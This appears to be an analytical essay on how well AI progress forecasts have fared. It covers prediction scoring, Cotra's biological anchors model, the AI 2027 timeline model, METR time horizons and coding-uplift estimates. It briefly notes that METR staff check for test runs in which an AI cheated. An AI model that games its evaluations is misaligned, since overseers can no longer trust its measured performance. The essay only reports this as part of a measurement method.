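AI has also been slower to master practical tasks than mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that its author made in January. Each pair of predictions had an easier task, which the author gave AI an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one, which the author gave a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had solved the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad and beaten a Pokémon game. It had also arguably produced publishable mathematics and a simple visual novel. It was nowhere near organising a wedding, and the author couldn't find a clear case of it organising a child's birthday party.

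The forecasts look well calibrated on this small set of tasks. Five tasks forecast at 80% and five at 20% should give five successes by December, and about four by August is only slightly ahead of that pace. The author, however, concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than predicted.

### Telling skill from a lean towards fast progress

Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI, while Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated it. Part of the difference is that Todd's review includes most of 2026, when progress was faster. The rest comes largely from how they chose their forecasts, since a reviewer can find a set of forecasts that supports either conclusion. Todd mostly used the median answers of panels. Taylor collected notable public statements, and points out that people who make bold statements about next year usually expect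 a lot from AI.

Questions fixed in advance, like those of LEAP and the AI Digest survey, avoid the worst of this problem because nobody could choose them to fit the result. They can still give a misleading picture of AI as a whole. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, and *Hurtling through 2026* observes that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. For that reason, it did not raise the probability of much larger milestones just because the small ones had come early.

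A single fast period also makes everyone who expected fast progress look good. Suppose someone always predicts faster progress than the median forecaster and knows nothing else about AI. On ten unrelated questions, each with an even chance that progress beats the median forecast, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right on all ten. If all ten depend on whether the next generation of models is good, that chance rises to one in two. Real AI questions are somewhere in between. The same few models set the scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time-horizon tests, so those misses are closer to one surprise than to three.

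Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress since 2022, so their errors still look like more than bad luck. But Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

The AI Digest survey is a better test, because not everyone who expected fast progress forecast 2025 accurately. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

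The four benchmarks with percentage scores show why expecting more from AI hardly helped that year. The survey's median forecasts missed by 7.1, 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points, an average of 10.1. Adding ten points to every median would have changed the misses to 17.1, 10, 2.6 and 9.3, an average of 9.8. To do much better, a forecaster had to raise the forecasts for hacking and computer use and lower the one for software bugs, which takes some understanding of the tests. On the LEAP questions about 2026, however, adding ten points to every forecast would have helped.

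Forecasters who predict benchmark scores well may not be good at predicting when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ crucially on how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards HLMI, and accurate forecasts of the scores can't settle that disagreement. Revenue is a slightly more direct measure of that progress, since customers pay for work they find useful, and even the enthusiasts underestimated how fast it would grow.

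The only direct evidence on whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term forecasts comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, including risks from AI, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters didn't share a view of the long term that others could adopt. But the comparison covered risks, not arrival dates, and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

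To show skill, a forecaster's record would have to include questions on which predicting fast progress was wrong as well as some on which it was right. It would need ranges as well as single numbers, so that others could check the forecaster's calibration. The forecaster would also have to beat a simple extension of the trend, which participants in the 2022 tournament failed to do. The questions would have to cover what companies and governments do with AI as well as benchmarks, and span several years with different rates of progress.

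The order in which forecasters expect events is especially useful for judging their skill, because expecting everything sooner moves all the dates without changing their order. The researchers surveyed in 2022 did very badly on order. The correlation between the order they expected and the order in which AI reached the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2, and AI still hadn't mastered the milestone they expected soonest, Angry Birds, when Alexander checked. By this measure, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is better evidence of skill than anything in the *AI 2027* grades so far, because he put chatbots, written reasoning and agents in the right order before any of them was in wide use.

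## What one learns from a model based on computing power

Scores show how accurate a forecaster has been, but not which step of the reasoning went wrong. Finding that step requires checking the forecast's inputs one at a time. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, written in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is a good candidate for this. Many people in the field adopted its predicted date, Cotra published her inputs, and there is now enough data to check several of them.

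Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra's report treats computing power as the main bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, then when someone could afford it. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%.

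### How much computation a transformative model might need

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used biology to make six rough estimates, all assuming the algorithms of 2020.

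The lowest estimate starts from one human life. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, which makes 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because machines learn much less efficiently than people. For example, a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. The highest estimate covers all the animal brains in our evolutionary history. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm and estimated that these brains together performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

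Three other estimates start from the size of the brain. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would use 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times as much as a brain, and would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The trend in existing models suggested that a model of that size needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples. The total also depends on the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word, this is about a second. For learning a new profession, it could be months. (METR's time horizon is a different measure and describes a finished AI.) The cost of training is then

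FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, this gives 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's median for this case was slightly different, at 10³⁸ FLOP, because she worked with whole distributions instead of single numbers. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into three.

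The remaining anchor also assumes a long horizon, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Cotra was sceptical of it because, if it were right, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had managed to build one.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
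| Brain-sized model, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, long horizon (9 hours to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime figure is ten times higher than the calculation above suggests because Cotra lowered the probability that a transformative model would need only as much computing power as companies could already afford. If so little were enough, some company would probably have built one by then.

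The weights are her judgment. For instance, she gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but she could see how someone might say a third, which would make the median much later.

### When someone could afford it

The second half of the report multiplies three quantities:

affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the values Cotra used. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and that figure to double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The next table uses three years for the algorithmic halving time.

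| | 2025 | 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion | $446 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Gain from better algorithms since 2020 | 3.2 times | 512 times |
| Affordable effective compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10³⁴ |

The medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The product is 1.9 × 10³⁴ in 2046, so it reaches that amount between 2046 and 2047.

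A rough count shows why the whole model's median is close to this date. By 2047 the medians of the three cheaper anchors, which have a combined weight of 35%, are all affordable. Half of the medium-horizon anchor's distribution is also affordable, which adds 15% for a total of 50%. The count is crude because each anchor is a wide distribution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the full model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050.

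These are dates when the computation becomes affordable, and transformative AI could arrive earlier or later. Cotra expected the model's dates to be too early in the next few years, because a shortage of data or slow testing might hold developers back, and too late in the distant future, because people would probably have found another route by then. Hadshar notes that she was willing to use the model as a rough forecast for dates 10 to 50 years ahead.

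### Why Cotra moved to 2040

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040.

Her most important reason was a change in what she thought a transformative model would have to do. In 2020 she had assumed it would have to do almost any job a person can do remotely, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build AI that could do the other jobs. Such a model might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does, which made short training horizons more plausible. With the inputs in the last table, affordable effective compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, so moving from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one brings the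 date forward by about ten years.

She also found that her starting figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. She had used the price of an outgoing chip, ignored the discounts that large companies get, and assumed that developers would use their chips less efficiently than they did. Correcting the figure moves her forecast only about three years earlier. A downturn in technology shares had the opposite effect, because it made a $1 billion training run by 2025 look less likely.

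A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that none of these changes simply raised the rate at which algorithms improve. That rate turned out to be the input with the largest measured error.

### How the growth rate moves the date

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 model with newer estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by the newer estimates it grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander discusses the results in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (February 2026).

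If growth is constant, the waiting time is

years = log(FLOP required ÷ FLOP available now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The following dates start from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
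| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates in the first column are earlier than Cotra's own because her inputs imply slower growth after 2025. Those in the second column are probably too early for the most demanding anchors, since spending can't multiply every year for long. Still, the faster rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten years. The faster rate also counts against the lifetime anchor, because 2025 has passed and the economy isn't growing by 30% a year.

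Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, though they didn't account for companies also training their models for longer. They assumed that better algorithms would make computation 1.3 times as effective each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. Correcting only that number moves the medium-horizon date from 2041 to 2032, while correcting everything else moves it only to 2037.

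Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, originally gave a median of 2043. Crox got 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates. Alexander finds this somewhat encouraging, because one or two corrections turn a forecast about 20 years too late into one that matches current opinion. But current opinion may also be wrong, so the match is weak evidence that the anchors were right.

### Yudkowsky's objection

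In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the whole method was unsound. He said that a brain and an AI may do the same work in very different ways, so the computing power a brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI will need. He also expected someone to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900, even though they already had the materials.

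Yudkowsky thought that people would keep producing estimates like this without learning anything from them. In Alexander's paraphrase, someone will publish another one two years before the end of the world, and it will put AGI 30 years away. Open Philanthropy replied that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years, so its date doesn't keep moving later. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that AGI is always forecast to be 30 years away, but it doesn't show that the date is right, because a method can be consistently wrong.

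Karnofsky, also at Open Philanthropy, defended the method differently. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the weaknesses critics have named but values the method for setting limits on the date. For example, Cotra gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough, so a person who expects that much to become affordable this century can't easily dismiss transformative AI this century. The method was less successful at limiting how soon AI might come. Astral Codex Ten notes that the report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

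The two sides still disagree about who was right. Alexander thinks the new approach Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared, since AI has improved mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. He credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI before 2050, because Yudkowsky had argued that either existing methods would work sooner or someone would replace them. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, argues that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part, that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method stands.

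Crox's comparison can't settle this, because it tests only the second half of the report. Nobody will know how much computation a transformative model takes until someone has trained one. But the 2022 revision gives Yudkowsky some support. Cotra lowered the requirement mainly because she reconsidered which jobs AI would have to do, without drawing on any new fact about brains. An estimate that can change a thousandfold for that reason isn't closely tied to biology.

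### What the tournament forecasters put in

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions close to three of Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of the computation required.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
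| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Chance that enough computation is affordable by 2050** | 46% | 20% |

The superforecasters' inputs imply a median of about 2090, with a range from about 2065 to after 2100. Simon and Vasco also give 2090 as the median from Cotra's own most conservative inputs.

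Spending made the most difference. If the largest training run costs $35 million in 2024 and the cost doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only about $300 million in 2050. Many forecasters had added a modest increase to current costs, whereas Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it had a chance of building transformative AI. By July 2023, a training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Their figure for FLOP per dollar was also out of date by then. It differed from Cotra's partly because the question was about retail prices, but five of the eight forecasters on one team had also relied on faulty data.

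The year 2090 isn't the superforecasters' own forecast. Nobody had asked them how much computation a transformative model needs, and they probably wouldn't have accepted Cotra's model. With their inputs, her model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%, although that question defined transformative AI slightly differently, as economic growth above 15% in a single year.

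Their estimate for algorithms was the only one more optimistic than Cotra's, and it was closer to the rate that Epoch AI later measured. But the question covered only image recognition, and Cotra had good reason to think that progress might be faster on one narrow task than towards transformative AI.

### What a careful reader could have seen

Cotra pointed out the weakest input in her 2020 report, so a reader could have found it without knowing anything about algorithms. She wrote that of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her estimate came mainly from one paper, by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. She knew of one other study,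 from 2013, but hadn't examined it in detail. She assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, and told readers that they might reasonably disagree.

Rejecting her adjustment would have brought a reader part of the way to Epoch AI's figure. A halving every 16 months makes computation about 1.7 times as effective each year, and using 1.7 instead of 1.3 in the simple calculation moves the medium-horizon date from 2041 to 2037. To get closer, the reader would have had to doubt that the paper's result applied to the most advanced AI. Hernandez and Brown had chosen an easy accuracy target, and later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

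Some readers did question the algorithm estimate. The blogger nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model could depend on one or two doubtful numbers, and mentioned the single paper behind the estimate, though his main complaint was about the price of chips. In 2022, a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether Cotra still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested one every year. A yearly doubling gives 2035 in the simple calculation. Marius Hobbhahn, who now works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also expected faster progress in algorithms. He argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra had used single numbers instead of distributions for important inputs.

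That last criticism helps to explain which part of the model mattered most. The computation required was by far the most uncertain part, with the six anchors giving dates from 2029 to 2052 at 3.6-fold growth. But Cotra had included that uncertainty by spreading her weights over all six. She used a single rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor, so her result left out the possibility of much faster progress, and its median was too late.

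Changing the model's inputs wouldn't necessarily have revealed this. Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress from a halving every 1.6 years to one every 2.7 years and found the results barely changed. Epoch AI measured a rate equivalent to a halving every seven or eight months, far outside the range she tried. Cotra's model also caps the total gain from better algorithms, so a user who entered a much faster rate could have reached the cap and concluded that algorithms hardly mattered.

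Her warnings were also an imperfect guide. She described her forecasts of chip prices as the estimates most likely to be "knowably mistaken", but by Crox's comparison they were fairly accurate. A reader in 2020 could have made a short list of suspect inputs but couldn't have known which would turn out wrong, or whether they would be too high or too low.

Someone who knew only Cotra's original median of 2050 couldn't tell that it depended on a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars, or that her conservative and aggressive inputs gave chances from 2% to 45% by 2036. When newer data on algorithms appeared in 2022, they couldn't use it. They could have copied Cotra's new median of 2040 that summer, but her revision didn't correct the rate of algorithmic progress either. A reader who understood the model could have made that correction at once and moved their forecast to the mid-2030s.

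That advantage depended on changing the right number. The superforecasters also replaced Cotra's inputs with their own, after months of discussion in which some teams cited her report. With their inputs, the model gave a date 40 years later than hers.

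## What one learns from models based on task length and coding speed

Cotra had to guess how much computing power a transformative AI would need. Newer forecasting models start from a measurement of existing AI, such as the length of the tasks it completes or how much it speeds up programmers. Forecasters extend the trend in that measurement to the level an automated coder would need. They still have to guess that level, but new measurements come out several times a year, so they can notice mistakes in the trend sooner.

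### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. An AI then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR's staff check for runs in which it cheated. They then fit a curve that gives the AI's chance of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

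If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply that k is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 had a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The curve is shallow, so the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one, and a small change in success rates can move it a long way.

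A 50% chance of success also hides large differences between tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts a task as two hours long if a freelancer or new employee could do it in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI did worse on messier work. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't simply take over an experienced employee's working day.

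Forecasters use the measure mainly for its trend. METR found that exponential growth fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The trend is better established than the horizon of any one model. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans almost 15 months of progress.

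*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would shift the date when the trend reaches a given horizon by about five months in either direction.

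*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found a different problem, which is that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the 50% horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while horizons were below 30 minutes. It can't explain the rapid growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already more than 2 hours.

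### The faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* used two methods. One extended METR's trend to the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. The other started from the RE-Bench research problems and added time for the gap between a high benchmark score and real work. Both allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

Eli Lifland also gave a 45% chance that horizons would grow faster than exponentially even without that speed-up. In this case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

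d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. The total never exceeds 10d, so if the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months. The next table shows how long an AI would need to reach two possible targets, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Target | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 1 year of work | 61 months | 36 months |
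| 25 minutes | 10 years of work | 78 months | 40 months |
| 15 seconds | 1 year of work | 94 months | 43 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that can manage only 15-second tasks is seven months behind one that can manage 25-minute tasks. The forecast date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and little on the measured task length.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the model. Titotal argued that the forecasters had little evidence for faster-than-exponential growth, that they chose their curve arbitrarily, and that it fitted METR's past results poorly. A graph they posted on social media didn't show a typical run of the model. In the RE-Bench method, they fitted a curve to the scores but then used their own judgement for the date when AI would reach the top score.

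Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He admitted the graph was misleading, accepted some smaller corrections and awarded titotal $500. He also agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but defended the idea behind it, which is that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. This is presumably because an AI that can run a century-long project has few skills left to learn. Even without this acceleration, he thought the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was above 10%.

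The more important disagreement was about using numbers that nobody has measured. Lifland thought a forecast should include every factor that matters, even if it means estimating some of them by intuition, and he invited critics to build a better model. He accepted that the number of adjustable values was a reason to distrust the result, and that he had probably unintentionally tuned some of them to fit his existing beliefs.

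One reader answered that this made the forecast a different kind of evidence, showing that well-informed people with good track records found a date plausible and could find curves to match it. The reader gave that some weight, but less than a simple extrapolation of measured trends. This seems fair, though the modelling also changed Kokotajlo's own forecast, which he had moved to 2028 largely because of it.

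The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* was too early, but not by years. One person who replied to tdo pointed out that the curve showed an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes that August. AI reached three hours in April 2026.

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, but task length remained its main input until the following summer. In April 2026, newer measurements led Kokotajlo and Lifland to cut their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings the forecast arrival of an automated coder forward by about six months. Someone who saw only that his median had moved to mid-2028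 couldn't tell that part of the change came from measurements and part from an impression.

### A forecast with three inputs

By August the forecasters thought the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If programmers finish in one day what would have taken two without AI, the uplift is 2.

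An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the August model assumes that this gain doubles at a fixed rate. If u is the uplift now, U is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and d is the doubling time in months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Twenty-one months from mid-August 2026 is May 2028, the date Lifland and colleagues give for the automated coder in this version.

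The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

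The target is the most speculative input, because nobody has seen an automated coder, but raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months. Current uplift has a much larger effect. The values in the table all come from evidence the forecasters considered, and the resulting dates span more than two and a half years.

### Where the three numbers come from

The low estimates of *current uplift* come from a METR study that found AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The high estimate comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers had a geometric mean of 4. Lifland and colleagues also cite Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which covers all AI research work, not just coding. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement based on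 all of these.

We have good reason to discount programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved much since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at judging how much time they save.

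The *doubling time* comes from the same staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

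A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time. If staff always report three times the real gain, both surveys are too high by the same factor. If the exaggeration grows, though, the doubling time will look too short. Suppose the first survey was accurate, but the true uplift by April was 2 instead of 4. The gain then rose only from 0.25 to 1, which is two doublings in seven months, so the uncorrected doubling time becomes 3.5 months instead of two.

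The *target* comes from the full AI Futures Model, which gives an uplift of 32 in its median case. The forecasters lowered this figure to 20 because the model doesn't account for AI's ability to complete coding tasks even when it is less efficient at them than people.

The full model also tracks changes in computing power, and its doubling time can shrink as AI takes over the remaining coding tasks. Each forecaster combines the uplift method with the older horizon method and one based on revenue. The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score. Annual revenue at the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the forecasters guess how much the leading company will be earning when the automated coder arrives. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers,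 which the method doesn't model directly.

The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Brendan Halstead's results from the model were a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. The published dates therefore already include some allowance for the model being wrong, and a reader who adds more may count the same doubt twice.

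### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

The largest challenge to the horizon method came from data about AI companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used ECI scores to estimate the METR horizons of the companies' models. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

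Naam also compared the companies' data with the most capable model as of 1 September, whose 80% horizon he put at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare the same models on benchmarks and at work.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on how often agents completed research tasks without human help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

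Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two bands for each month gives a rough idea of how OpenAI's internal horizons have changed.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are especially uncertain, because they are for tasks much shorter than those in either band. Still, the October figure is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly more slowly than in METR's measurements, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam's claim that real progress is far slower than the forecasts therefore looks right for reliable work but not for work that succeeds half the time.

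Naam lists three objections to his analysis. ECI may be a poor guide to a model's time horizon, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and some of the tasks in the internal data may be impossible. The third is especially important at 80% success. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an AI must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88.

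Part of the gap may also come from how well the people doing the tasks know the code. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who already know the code, a two-hour OpenAI task is harder than a two-hour METR task.

These explanations probably account for some of the gap, but it still looks larger than specialists expected. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt had estimated that 50% horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. He saw no sign that this gap was growing quickly.

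The day before Naam's article, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new test that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, it is about 18 times the October figure in the last table. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff may have been using other models for much of that month.

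METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to train AI.

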